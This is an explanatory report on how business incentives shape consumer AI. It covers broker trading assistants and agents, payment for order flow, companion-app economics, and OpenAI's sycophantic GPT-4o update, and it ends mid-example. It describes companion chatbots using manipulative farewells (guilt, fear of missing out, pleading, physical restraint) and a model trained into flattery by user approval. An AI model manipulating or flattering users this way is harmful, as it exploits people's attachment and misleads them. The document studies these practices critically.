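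In return, FXCM showed the firm its competitors' prices in real time and gave it the trade whenever prices tied. FXCM also added a smaller markup to the firm's prices than to its competitors'. For a while, the firm could hold a client's order briefly and then execute it at the price from the start or end of the delay, whichever was better for the firm. A later company filing on CapEdge names the firm as Effex Capital and summarises a complaint by the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulator. The NFA alleged that Effex routinely took half of FXCM's daily orders and that its tactics denied clients better prices.

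The amounts per trade were tiny. If 21 dollars was 70 percent of the profit on a million dollars of trades, a client who traded 100,000 dollars contributed about 3 dollars, of which FXCM got 2.10. Few clients would notice this, so FXCM had little reason to fear losing them.

FXCM also hid the arrangement from its clients. In 2011 it published a chart of its market makers that named seven banks but put the largest market maker under "All Others". When an anonymous forum user described the arrangement fairly accurately in 2012, FXCM suggested that non-disclosure agreements prevented it from naming its market makers, although it had no such agreement with the largest one. FXCM staff also told the NFA that the company had no interest in any firm that traded with its retail clients.

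FXCM, its parent company and two founders settled the CFTC case without admitting or denying the findings. They agreed to a $7 million penalty and a ban on registering with the CFTC, according to Hedgeweek's *FXCM and founders fined USD7m over forex fraud*. The penalty was about 9 percent of what FXCM received from the arrangement, so the ban was probably the more serious punishment.

### AI tools at these brokers

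Plus500's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) describes how the company's marketing uses technology, including AI, to attract customers, keep them and drive "long-term monetisation". The company tests its retention messages by comparing customers who receive them with a control group, but the report describes general retention campaigns rather than a search for customers who lose money.

Plus500 also offers clients a tool called +Insights, which shows trends in other clients' trading. Since most CFD clients lose money, copying them is unlikely to be a good strategy. It is less clear that the tool helps Plus500 at its clients' expense. If it leads many clients to make the same trade, fewer of their positions offset each other, and the company must hedge more or take a larger risk.

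An AI assistant that recommends trades would create a more direct conflict. Suppose its advice raises the guessing client's success rate from 50 to 52 percent, so that he breaks even. A broker that keeps all his trades then earns nothing instead of 20 pounds per trade. A broker that always hedges still earns 10 pounds per trade. A broker that sorts its clients well can move him to the A-book, so good advice reduces its earnings only from 20 pounds per trade to 10. It earns more overall if he more than doubles his number of trades because he is no longer losing.

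The option to hedge therefore weakens a broker's incentive to give bad advice, but not its incentive to recommend too many trades, because the broker earns money from each trade whether or not it hedges.

A client can change books from one trade to the next, so a useful disclosure would tell him whether the broker plans to keep the trade the assistant is recommending. Regulators could also compare the advice clients in each book receive. If similar clients got worse recommendations when the broker kept their trades, that would be strong evidence of extraction.

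## AI assistants in trading apps

A broker that never takes the other side of its clients' trades can still earn more when they trade too much. Robinhood, an American trading app with roughly 29 million customers, charges no commission on shares or stock options. Instead, trading firms pay it to let them fill its customers' orders, which is called payment for order flow. Robinhood gets this money whether a customer gains or loses, but only if she trades. If the best advice an AI assistant in the app can give her is not to trade, and she follows it, Robinhood earns no trading revenue.

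### How payment for order flow works

Suppose the best public prices for a share are 49.98 dollars for sellers and 50.02 dollars for buyers, and a customer orders 100 shares.

1. The broker sends her order to a market maker instead of a stock exchange. Cielak (2026), in *Predictive Data Analytics in Retail Trading*, gives Citadel Securities and Virtu Financial as examples.
2. The market maker sells her the shares at 50.01 dollars, slightly better than the public price.
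3. If the shares are worth 50 dollars, halfway between the two public prices, the market maker expects to make 1 cent per share, or 1 dollar in total.
4. The market maker pays the broker for the order. In a regulatory filing for the last quarter of 2025, Robinhood reported that one firm paid it 12.35 percent of the gap between the public prices during regular market hours. Here that comes to 49 cents, which leaves the market maker 51 cents.

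The customer paid no commission and got a better price than the exchanges were showing, so the 49 cents is not entirely a hidden charge. But the broker might prefer a market maker that pays it more over one that gives customers better prices. If another firm paid the broker 80 cents and charged the customer $50.02, the broker would gain 31 cents and the customer would pay a dollar more. American rules limit this by requiring brokers to look for the best price reasonably available.

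Those rules don't affect the broker's interest in the number of trades. If she sells the next day at 49.99 dollars, with the public prices unchanged, she has lost 2 dollars and the broker has earned 99 cents. The broker also has an interest in what she trades, because the same order would bring in 12 cents instead of 49 on a share with a gap of only 1 cent between the public prices.

The market maker is still the customer's counterparty, which gives the broker a slight interest in the customer's losses too. The Information explains that payments for orders typically reflect how much trading firms expect to earn from filling them. Because of adverse selection, these firms would probably pay a broker less if its customers became much better at reacting to news first.

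### Where Robinhood's revenue comes from

Robinhood's results for the third quarter of 2026 show how much the company depends on trading. The figures come from EconoTimes' *Robinhood Sets Revenue Record as Third-Quarter Profit Falls 14%* (2026), and the last column and the "other" rows are calculated from them.

| Source | Revenue, millions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 399 | 28.0% |
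| Event contracts | 173 | 12.1% |
| Shares | 121 | 8.5% |
| Cryptocurrency | 120 | 8.4% |
| Other transactions | 54 | 3.8% |
| **All transactions** | **867** | **60.9%** |
| Everything else, including subscriptions | 557 | 39.1% |

An option, the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a set date, often expires worthless. Options brought in 3.3 times as much as shares. Event contracts, the yes-or-no bets that prediction markets sell, brought in more than six times as much as a year earlier and now bring in more than shares.

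Tensions in the Middle East unsettled markets that quarter and led investors to trade more, according to KSL's *Robinhood's quarterly profit falls as softer crypto activity outweighs robust trading*. A broker paid per trade does well when markets are volatile, which is often when a long-term investor would do best to leave her savings alone.

Robinhood's transaction revenue averaged about 30 dollars per customer for the quarter. Its subscription, Robinhood Gold, costs 5 dollars a month, or 15 dollars a quarter. So even with a subscriber, Robinhood may earn more from her trades than from her fee, and it must earn far more from very active traders.

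### What the assistants do

Robinhood Gold subscribers get Cortex, a chatbot that answers questions about their holdings, researches investments and helps with orders. If a customer asks for a trade, Cortex may fill in the order form, but according to its disclosure document, Robinhood won't execute the trade until the customer confirms it. Axios' *Robinhood bets on the future of retail investing* (2025) describes a demonstration in which one prompt asked for five stocks that the market had "unfairly punished" and another asked for a way to trade on a football game. Both prompts presuppose that the customer will trade, but for many people a more useful question would be whether to trade at all.

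In September 2026 Robinhood went further and announced agents that can trade for customers. A customer names her agent, puts money in a separate account for it, chooses an AI model and types instructions such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". She has to approve each trade unless she turns that setting off. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports seeing a choice of two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. Robinhood (2026) also plans a feature called Loops, which will let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock, for example by looking for opportunities overnight.

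Customers can add paid data services to their agents for 5 to 30 dollars a month, after a free month. Someone who gives an agent 2,000 dollars and pays 30 dollars a month for data must earn 18 percent a year to cover the subscription. Of the nine services with announced prices, at least three focus on options activity, including one that promises to help find "your next options trade".

Other brokers are also adding AI tools. Public, a smaller American broker, launched one in November 2025 that lets customers design their own funds. Public, eToro and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also let customers connect outside AI agents, according to Roberts.

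### Agents that customers bring themselves

Since May 2026, Robinhood has let customers connect Claude, ChatGPT or another outside assistant to their accounts. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* lists what the assistant can read, including the customer's balances, order history and watchlists in all her Robinhood accounts. It can trade only in the account she has set aside for it. At first these assistants could trade only shares, but Robinhood soon added options.

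The companies behind these assistants earn their money in different ways:

| | Cortex | Robinhood Agents | Customer's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who offers it | Robinhood | Robinhood, using outside models | An outside AI company |
| What the customer pays for it | Gold subscription | A charge per token, with one model free until the end of 2026 | Whatever the AI company charges |
| Who earns from its trades | Robinhood | Robinhood | Robinhood |

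An AI company that charges per token (a short piece of text, the unit AI companies usually use to measure use) earns more when an agent checks prices every minute, whether or not it trades. A company that charges a flat subscription benefits when the agent checks less often, because the company pays for the computing. Neither company has an obvious reason to prefer that the agent trade options rather than shares.

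A customer who brings her own agent avoids one conflict of interest in the advice she gets, but Robinhood still decides which data and tools outside agents get and which products they can trade. Even an agent whose provider doesn't profit from trades can trade too much if its user tells it to look for opportunities all night.

Since similar models are available both inside and outside the app, researchers could test for steering by giving the same Anthropic model the same portfolio and question in both places, then comparing how many trades it suggests and how often it suggests options. Some differences could arise because the app may supply different data, but if the model consistently suggested options more often inside the app, that would be hard to explain without steering.

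So far, relatively few people use these agents. Customers had opened more than 150,000 agentic accounts by late September, about one for every 190 customers. Roberts writes that agents transact on the platform nearly 30 million times a day, but the figure in Robinhood's announcement is for uses of its tools, which include looking up a price. In July, a Robinhood executive told The Information that some customers seemed to use their agents mainly for research, and that others were racing agents against each other or against themselves.

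It is also unclear how much Robinhood will earn from agents' trades. The Information points out that if agents act on news faster than people, market makers will profit less from the agents' orders and may pay less for them. If agents' strategies are easy to predict, market makers may pay more. Robinhood could therefore earn the most per trade from agents that are bad at trading. It could still benefit from good ones if they trade often enough. Robinhood also doesn't pay for the computing when customers bring their own agents.

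### What trading more costs

*Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, by Brad Barber and Terrance Odean (2000), is the best-known evidence that active investors do worse. They followed 66,465 households at a large American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. After costs, the fifth of households that traded most earned 11.4 percent a year, while the fifth that traded least earned 18.5 percent and the market returned 17.9 percent. At those rates, 10,000 dollars would have grown over six years to about 19,100 dollars for the most active group and 27,700 for the least active.

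Trading costs explain most of the gap in returns between the two groups of households. The households chose how much to trade, so the active ones might have been worse at picking shares, but the two groups' returns barely differed before costs.

That cost has fallen a lot. In Barber and Odean's data, buying a share and later selling it cost about 4 percent of the money traded, mostly in commissions. In the 100-share example above, it cost 2 dollars on 5,000, or 0.04 percent. Someone who trades large companies' shares on a commission-free app loses far less per trade than those households did, though she may trade more because trading seems free, and she may owe more tax on short-term gains.

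Options can cost far more to trade than shares. Suppose an option contract costs 110 dollars to buy and would fetch 100 dollars if sold immediately. Buying and selling it once costs 9 percent, more than 200 times the percentage cost of the share trade. An assistant that nudged a customer from shares to options could easily do her more harm than one that doubled the number of shares she traded. Robinhood also earns the most from options. Cielak cites research by Tim de Silva, Eric So and Kevin Smith, who found that unsophisticated investors often suffer double-digit percentage losses on options around volatile events.

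People can also lose money by all buying the same shares at once. Barber, Odean and two colleagues studied this in *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (2022), using records of how many Robinhood customers held each share between 2018 and 2020. The shares that customers rushed into each day did, on average, 4.7 percent worse than expected over the next 20 trading days. The researchers attributed this partly to the app's design, including a "Top Movers" list that drew attention to shares whose price had just changed sharply.

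However, *The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd* (Welch, 2022) found that a portfolio reflecting Robinhood customers' combined holdings performed well over roughly the same period. Customers mostly held shares in heavily traded companies, and they bought more when the market crashed in March 2020. The losses came from fashionable purchases, which were a small part of what they owned.

AI agents could ease or worsen these rushes. An agent might ignore a list of exciting shares that would tempt its owner. But if hundreds of thousands of people ask the same few models for five stocks that have fallen further than they should have, many may get the same five.

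Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied an older automated tool at an Indian broker that recommended a portfolio to each customer. Customers who had held fewer than five shares became better diversified and earned better returns. Those who had held more than ten shares traded more after adopting the tool but did no better on average. A broker paid by the trade would gain from the second group's extra trading even though those customers, on average, did not. The tool was much simpler than today's assistants, and customers couldn't get it to recommend a new strategy every day, so its effects may have been milder.

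### The rule that the SEC proposed and withdrew

Robinhood has changed its app under pressure before. The app used to show digital confetti when customers traded and let new customers scratch off a virtual ticket to reveal a free share. A January 2024 settlement with Massachusetts required Robinhood to remove these features, along with celebratory images tied to how often people traded, as Cielak recounts.

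A model that predicts when a particular customer is most likely to trade, and sends her a message at that moment, is much harder to spot than confetti. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stockbrokers, proposed a rule for such tools. The SEC observed that some trading apps seemed to borrow strategies that gambling companies use "to encourage frequent repeat betting".

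The rule would have required brokers and investment advisers to check whether their predictive tools put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's. If a tool did, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, not just disclose it to the customer. For example, a broker whose model chose notifications partly by the revenue they would bring in might have had to remove revenue as a factor.

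Brokers and their trade groups objected that the proposed rule covered almost any calculation that might influence an investor, even one in an ordinary spreadsheet. They also argued that it would discourage helpful tools and that existing rules already dealt with the problem. The complaint about breadth had some merit, since the SEC had defined the technology to include any "similar method or process" that guides investment behaviour. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, under new leadership.

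### Explaining each nudge to the customer

Cielak proposes a lighter rule that would let brokers keep sending personalised prompts but require them to disclose the main factors behind each one. His example is Margaret, a software engineer who tends to buy shares in small technology companies after big announcements. When the chipmaker Nvidia's share price falls 5 percent, her app urges her to "grab the dip before it disappears" and shows a shrinking progress bar.

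To identify the factors, Cielak would use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Suppose the app's model gives Margaret a 10 percent chance of trading on an ordinary day. Knowing her habits alone raises that to 16 percent, knowing about the price fall alone raises it to 14 percent, and knowing both raises it to 30 percent. The method averages what each fact adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

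- Her habits: (6 + 16) ÷ 2 = 11 percentage points
- The price fall: (4 + 14) ÷ 2 = 9 percentage points

Together these account for the full 20-point rise. The app could then tell Margaret that it had sent the message mainly because of her trading habits, and she might reasonably take it less seriously as news about Nvidia. The exact calculation becomes very long with many factors, so Cielak would allow approximations.

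He recognises difficulties, including trade secrets, the cost to small firms and the danger that customers will ignore the disclosures as more fine print. A bigger problem is that customers can't tell from the factors what the model is for. A model built to help Margaret and one built to make her trade could both rely on her habits and the price fall. It would probably be more useful to tell her that the broker earns money if she acts on the message, and how people who acted on similar messages fared.

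The method also works better for notifications than for conversations. If a model scores customers on a few dozen measurements, those measurements can be ranked. But a chatbot's advice after a ten-minute discussion of options may depend on thousands of words, and ranking them would tell the customer very little.

### Whether the existing rules cover assistants

The industry's main reply is that brokers already have to behave well. Under Regulation Best Interest, in force since 2020, a broker that recommends an investment to an ordinary customer must act in the customer's best interest and not put its own interest first. The broker also may not recommend a series of trades that is excessive as a whole, even if each trade looks reasonable.

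That is a good answer if the assistant's suggestions count as the broker's recommendations. But Cortex's user agreement has a section headed "Not Investment Advice", and Robinhood told Roberts that hosting agents isn't financial advice either. It considers following an agent's suggestion much like asking the internet or a friend. Robinhood's web page advertising the agents, *Put institutional power to work*, warns that the company "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" third-party agents and that customers bear all the risk.

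This seems fair for an agent that the customer brings herself, since Robinhood didn't build Claude and can't see everything she has told it. The comparison with a friend is weaker for an agent that Robinhood offers in its own app and equips with its own tools, and weaker still for Cortex, which Robinhood owns. If Cortex picks five stocks and then fills in an order for one, many customers would call that a recommendation. Regulators look at the circumstances, including whether a message reasonably looks like a call to act, so a disclaimer alone doesn't decide whether it is a recommendation.

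In June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives, including Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, asked the SEC to revisit the issues behind its 2023 proposal. They asked whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses a third-party AI agent, when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether agents or their providers would have to act in the user's best interest. They also asked whether agents trained on similar data might all trade the same way. They requested answers by 31 July.

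If the SEC decided that neither the broker nor the AI company was making a recommendation, a customer could receive detailed personal advice without anyone having a duty to ensure it was sound. A narrower rule than the 2023 proposal could address this by treating an assistant's suggestion as the broker's own whenever the broker supplies the assistant. Outside agents would need separate treatment, since a broker can't easily vouch for software it doesn't control.

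Brokers could also publish their customers' results. European CFD brokers have to disclose what share of their retail accounts lose money, and a trading app could report the typical return on its agentic accounts after trading costs, token charges and data subscriptions. Comparing that return with other customers' returns would be rough, because people who try agents probably differ from those who don't. Robinhood could measure the effect of a new feature such as Loops more reliably by turning it on for a random half of the customers who ask for it, then comparing how often the two halves trade and how much money they have a year later.

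## Companion apps that earn from time and attachment

Companion apps offer chatbots that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. They earn money when users are attached enough to keep coming back, whether or not that is good for them. Replika gives each user a single companion, while Character.AI and Chai let people choose from a huge number of characters, many written by other users.

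### How the apps make money

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, one-off purchases and ads, in different mixes. Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue* reports that Replika earns more per user by charging up front, but fewer people start using it. Character.AI lets anyone chat for free and sells its heaviest users a subscription for $9.99 a month. Chai shows ads and sells premium features. Its revenue more than doubled in 2025 after it aimed its marketing at "highly engaged, high-lifetime-value users", according to Pulse 2.0's *CHAI*.

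Companion apps took in $150 million on mobile phones in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive, Colin Adams, had to explain its finances to the court under oath. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) summarises his declaration. The company had about 12 million monthly users. The computing figure below is the monthly average for January to August 2026, calculated from PYMNTS's total. The other figures are for around August.

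| | Per month | Per monthly user |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $2.8 million | $0.23 |
| Advertising | $2.5 million | $0.21 |
| Computing costs | $7.0 million | $0.58 |
| Operating loss | $8–9 million | $0.67–0.75 |

Character.AI introduced ads only in mid-2025, and a year later they brought in almost half its revenue. Computing alone still cost more than subscriptions and ads brought in together, even after the company halved its cost per token in January 2026, according to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*.

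### What an extra hour is worth

Active users spend about 120 minutes a day on Character.AI, according to the declaration. An earlier chief executive had put the figure at 80 minutes. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compared that with 95 minutes for TikTok and 70 for Instagram at the time.

If all 12 million monthly users spent two hours a day on the app, they would use it for 720 million hours a month. Each hour would cost about 1 cent in computing and bring in about a third of a cent from ads. Many surely don't open the app every day, so the real cost and ad revenue per hour are higher. If only a fifth are active on a given day, an hour costs about 5 cents and brings in less than 2. Either way, computing costs nearly three times as much as the ads bring in, assuming most of the computing goes into answering users.

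A subscriber pays nothing extra for another hour of chat, so that hour only adds to the company's costs. At 5 cents an hour, someone who chats for seven hours a day costs the company more in a month than the $9.99 she pays.

Long conversations can still be profitable if they lead people to subscribe or stay subscribed. One subscription brings in as much as the ads shown to 48 average users, and if it lasts six months it brings in about 60 dollars. An extra hour of free chat that loses 3 cents therefore pays for itself if it raises the chance of a six-month subscription by about one in 2,000. This gives the company a strong reason to care about whatever makes people feel they can't do without the app, and little reason to care about time spent in the app for its own sake.

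Some users will pay much more than 9.99 dollars. According to the journalist Osawa, the South Korean company Wrtn earns about 17 dollars per user a month from storytelling apps for devoted anime and game fans, compared with 44 cents at Character.AI. Those fans may well think the apps are worth the price, but the difference shows how much a company could gain by turning casual users into devoted ones.

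### What chatbots reply when users say goodbye

Some people say goodbye to an AI companion before they close the app, which lets the company know they are about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens after users say goodbye.

The researchers first searched about 25,700 conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "ttyl". Users said goodbye in 23.2 percent of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, 11.5 percent of those on Flourish, a wellness app, and 11.8 percent of those from an earlier experiment. The rate was higher in longer conversations and passed 50 percent in some of the longest. Part of this increase may have come from the search method, which covered whole conversations and so had more text to match in longer ones.

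The researchers then audited six popular apps. They had a language model, GPT-4o, write the user's side of each conversation. After four exchanges it sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people classified the chatbot's reply. They did this 200 times per app and sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon;
- hinting at something the user will miss by leaving (fear of missing out);
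- implying that the chatbot will suffer if the user goes (emotional neglect);
- pressing the user to answer a question;
- ignoring the goodbye;
- writing as if the user could not leave without permission, for example by describing the character grabbing her arm.

PolyBuzz's chatbots used at least one of these in 59 percent of replies, Talkie's in 57 percent, Replika's in 31 percent, Character.AI's in 26.5 percent, Chai's in 13.5 percent and Flourish's in none.

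Early reports of the study said that apps responded to 43 percent of farewells with manipulation. The October 2025 version lowers the headline figure to 37 percent, which matches its counts for the five apps other than Flourish (374 manipulative replies out of 1,000). With Flourish included, the average would be 31 percent. The paper calls these "real farewells", but they were sent to real apps by simulated users.

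### What keeps people talking

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work in an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each participant talked with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. The participant could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent | Words written |
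|---|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |

All five messages kept people chatting longer than the polite goodbye. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It produced the study's best-known result, that manipulative farewells raise engagement by up to 14 times. That figure is for the number of messages people sent, and it is so large partly because people who got a polite goodbye sent almost none. Time spent chatting rose about sixfold, or by 82 seconds.

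Participants also rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message. Anger explained why people sent more messages and wrote more words after each of the five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests they protested in short bursts. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the increase. These explanations are less secure than the main result because the researchers randomly assigned the messages but not the feelings, which participants reported after the chat ended.

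In 75 percent of 250 conversations where people kept writing after saying they wanted to leave, they said so again. Many were polite about it, even to a chatbot that had just described grabbing them, but others weren't. One told a chatbot that had pleaded for its existence, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

In another experiment, the tactics made people more likely to feel manipulated, to want to quit the app and to speak badly of it. Needy and coercive messages caused these reactions most. The "one more thing" message, which kept people on the app longest, is neither needy nor coercive, so a company could perhaps use it without annoying many users.

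### Whether the tactics pay, and whether anyone chose them

At Character.AI's average rates, 82 more seconds bring in less than a twentieth of a cent from ads, and the computing costs more than that. The tactics could make money only by changing how many people return or subscribe, and the study suggests that at least some of them drive people away. If a subscriber would otherwise stay for another six months, raising her chance of quitting by one percentage point costs about 60 cents, which is a strong argument for politely letting her end a conversation.

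But people who say they want to quit often don't, and the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find "I need you" touching or hard to refuse. The companies could find out by comparing how long users stay subscribed after different farewells, which an experiment on people who had just met the companion can't show.

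The audit also doesn't show that anyone designed the replies to raise revenue. Language models learn from human conversation and fiction, where a reply like "leaving already?" is normal. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters, and some replies may have fit the character, such as a jealous vampire blocking the door. Replika told *Wired* in 2025 that its companion is designed to let users log off easily and encourages breaks, although its replies to almost a third of the audited farewells were manipulative.

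Flourish shows that a company can avoid such replies. It is a public benefit corporation and, unlike the other five, sold no premium features at the time. But it is also a wellness app rather than a place for role-play, so its business model may not be the reason it avoids them.

The rates at the other five apps don't follow an obvious commercial pattern either. Chai had the lowest rate, though it has the clearest public record of training chatbots to hold attention. Its paper *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a model that learned from users' behaviour which replies kept a conversation going. The chatbot wrote several possible replies, and the model discarded those it scored low. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened the average conversation by up to 70 percent and raised retention by more than 30 percent.

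That paper is now mainly of historical interest, since its chatbot was tiny by current standards. It is still better evidence of intent than the farewell audit, because the company wrote down its goal and measured its success. But it doesn't show that users were worse off. Replies that keep people talking may be funnier, kinder or more flattering, and the researchers reported conversation length and retention, not how people felt a month later.

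### Whether companions make people lonelier

Short experiments have mostly found that the apps help users. De Freitas also led six studies in 2024 that found a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos (Contrary Research summarises them). In one, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. He and his colleagues attribute the relief largely to feeling heard.

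Longer studies are less encouraging. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, describes one that followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. More use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and more loneliness predicted more use later. (Moen writes for the maker of another app.)

Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with AI. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, published in November 2026, found that 33 percent had used AI as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). About 93 percent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship,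 so most of those who used AI as a companion had one too.

Gallup's result would appear even if companions affected nobody. If 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of the lonely ones and a quarter of the others try a companion, then a third of users are lonely, compared with a seventh of non-users. The 12-month study is better because it can show whether loneliness or companion use came first. But someone whose relationship is slowly failing may turn to a chatbot in March and report more loneliness in September even if the chatbot didn't cause the increase.

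Random assignment deals with this problem if researchers assign the thing they want to study. In a four-week trial in 2025, MIT and OpenAI researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use different forms of ChatGPT, such as text or voice. People who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they had chosen how much to use it, so that finding is no better than a survey's.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they had gone back to using AI. Some participants said they had asked other people for help when they would normally have asked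 ChatGPT.

This is the strongest evidence of harm here, but it comes from people who mostly used ChatGPT for work and practical tasks, not from companion app users. A companion app might displace more human contact, because it competes directly with friends, or less, because some of its users have nobody else to talk to when they use it. The effect on loneliness was also modest (coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03), and participants knew they had given something up, which may have affected their answers.

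The short experiments and the longer studies can both be right, because a conversation can make someone feel better that night while a year of such conversations leaves her with fewer people to call. That would be bad for users, who would notice the benefit immediately but could easily blame the slower harm on something else. The company would still benefit, because it earns from users' time and attachment. A six-month trial that assigned companion users to different amounts of use could test this, and the companies could run one more cheaply than anyone else.

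### The lawsuits against Character.AI

The most serious allegations concern teenagers. Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company that October, and other families followed. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

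Character.AI settled several of these lawsuits in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the product had caused the deaths and injuries. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued the same month, alleging that the app "encourages suicide, self-injury, isolation, and psychological manipulation" and exposes minors to sexual content.

By then the company had given up a large part of its business with teenagers. In late 2025 it began removing open-ended chat for users under 18 and steering them towards features such as short videos. It also added age checks and links to helplines, according to Sacra. The company was facing lawsuits and regulators at the time, so the decision is only weak evidence that it would have sacrificed engagement voluntarily.

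Adams blamed the bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). But Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company also conceded in its filings that the business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs. The bankruptcy therefore can't be blamed on liability for harm alone.

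On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the app with a bid of more than 32 million dollars (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Disney will pay another 20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The bankruptcy court still has to approve both deals, at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

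The sale includes the app's chat histories. More than 40 state attorneys general objected to an earlier version of the sale, saying that the company's data covered over 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Character.AI says that the buyer will run the app, not trade in data, and that no accounts of users under 18 will be transferred. That exclusion covers only the minors the company has identified, so the new owner may still get the conversations of teenagers who passed as adults.

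The new owner will also take over the losses. At the costs in the declaration, it would have to raise monthly revenue per user from 44 cents to about $1.15 to break even. It could close that gap by cutting computing costs, showing more ads or pushing harder for subscriptions, and the users most likely to pay are those who are most attached.

### What regulators ask of companion apps

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to answer questions about their companion chatbots. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they design and approve characters, and how they measure harm to children. It issued the orders as part of a study and didn't accuse any company of breaking the law. The answers could reveal practices that outsiders can't see, such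 as whether a company tested different replies to a goodbye and chose the one that kept users talking longest.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was one of the first state laws on companion chatbots. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Since November 2025, New York has required a similar suicide procedure and a reminder every three hours that the companion isn't human.

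These laws mostly deal with deception and emergencies, and do little about the incentive to keep people attached. Someone who used an app for two hours a day, the average at Character.AI, would never reach a three-hour reminder. An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage more use, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

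Washington State's HB 2225, from 2026, comes closest to addressing the tactics in the farewell study. It forbids manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot, including simulated loneliness or guilt when the minor tries to end a conversation. This would cover "Please don't leave, I need you!" But "one more thing" expresses neither loneliness nor guilt, and it kept people in the experiment talking more than twice as long.

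A rule about farewells is at least easy to check. De Freitas and colleagues needed only 200 short conversations per app, and a regulator could repeat the audit every few months. It would be much harder to detect a chatbot that had learned to make people a little more dependent over a year without writing a sentence anyone would call manipulative.

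## How training on user approval changed ChatGPT

A chatbot can learn to please people in ways that harm them, even if nobody at the company wants it to. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it more often told users what pleased them rather than what was true or good for them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

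### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained updates to ChatGPT. Developers first showed the model examples of ideal answers. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measured whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them.

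The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The new signal and the update's other changes, such as those to memory, had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

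An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Someone asks about a weak business idea, and the model could reply in two ways:

| | Main reward | User approval |
|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Flattering reply | 0.60 | 0.90 |

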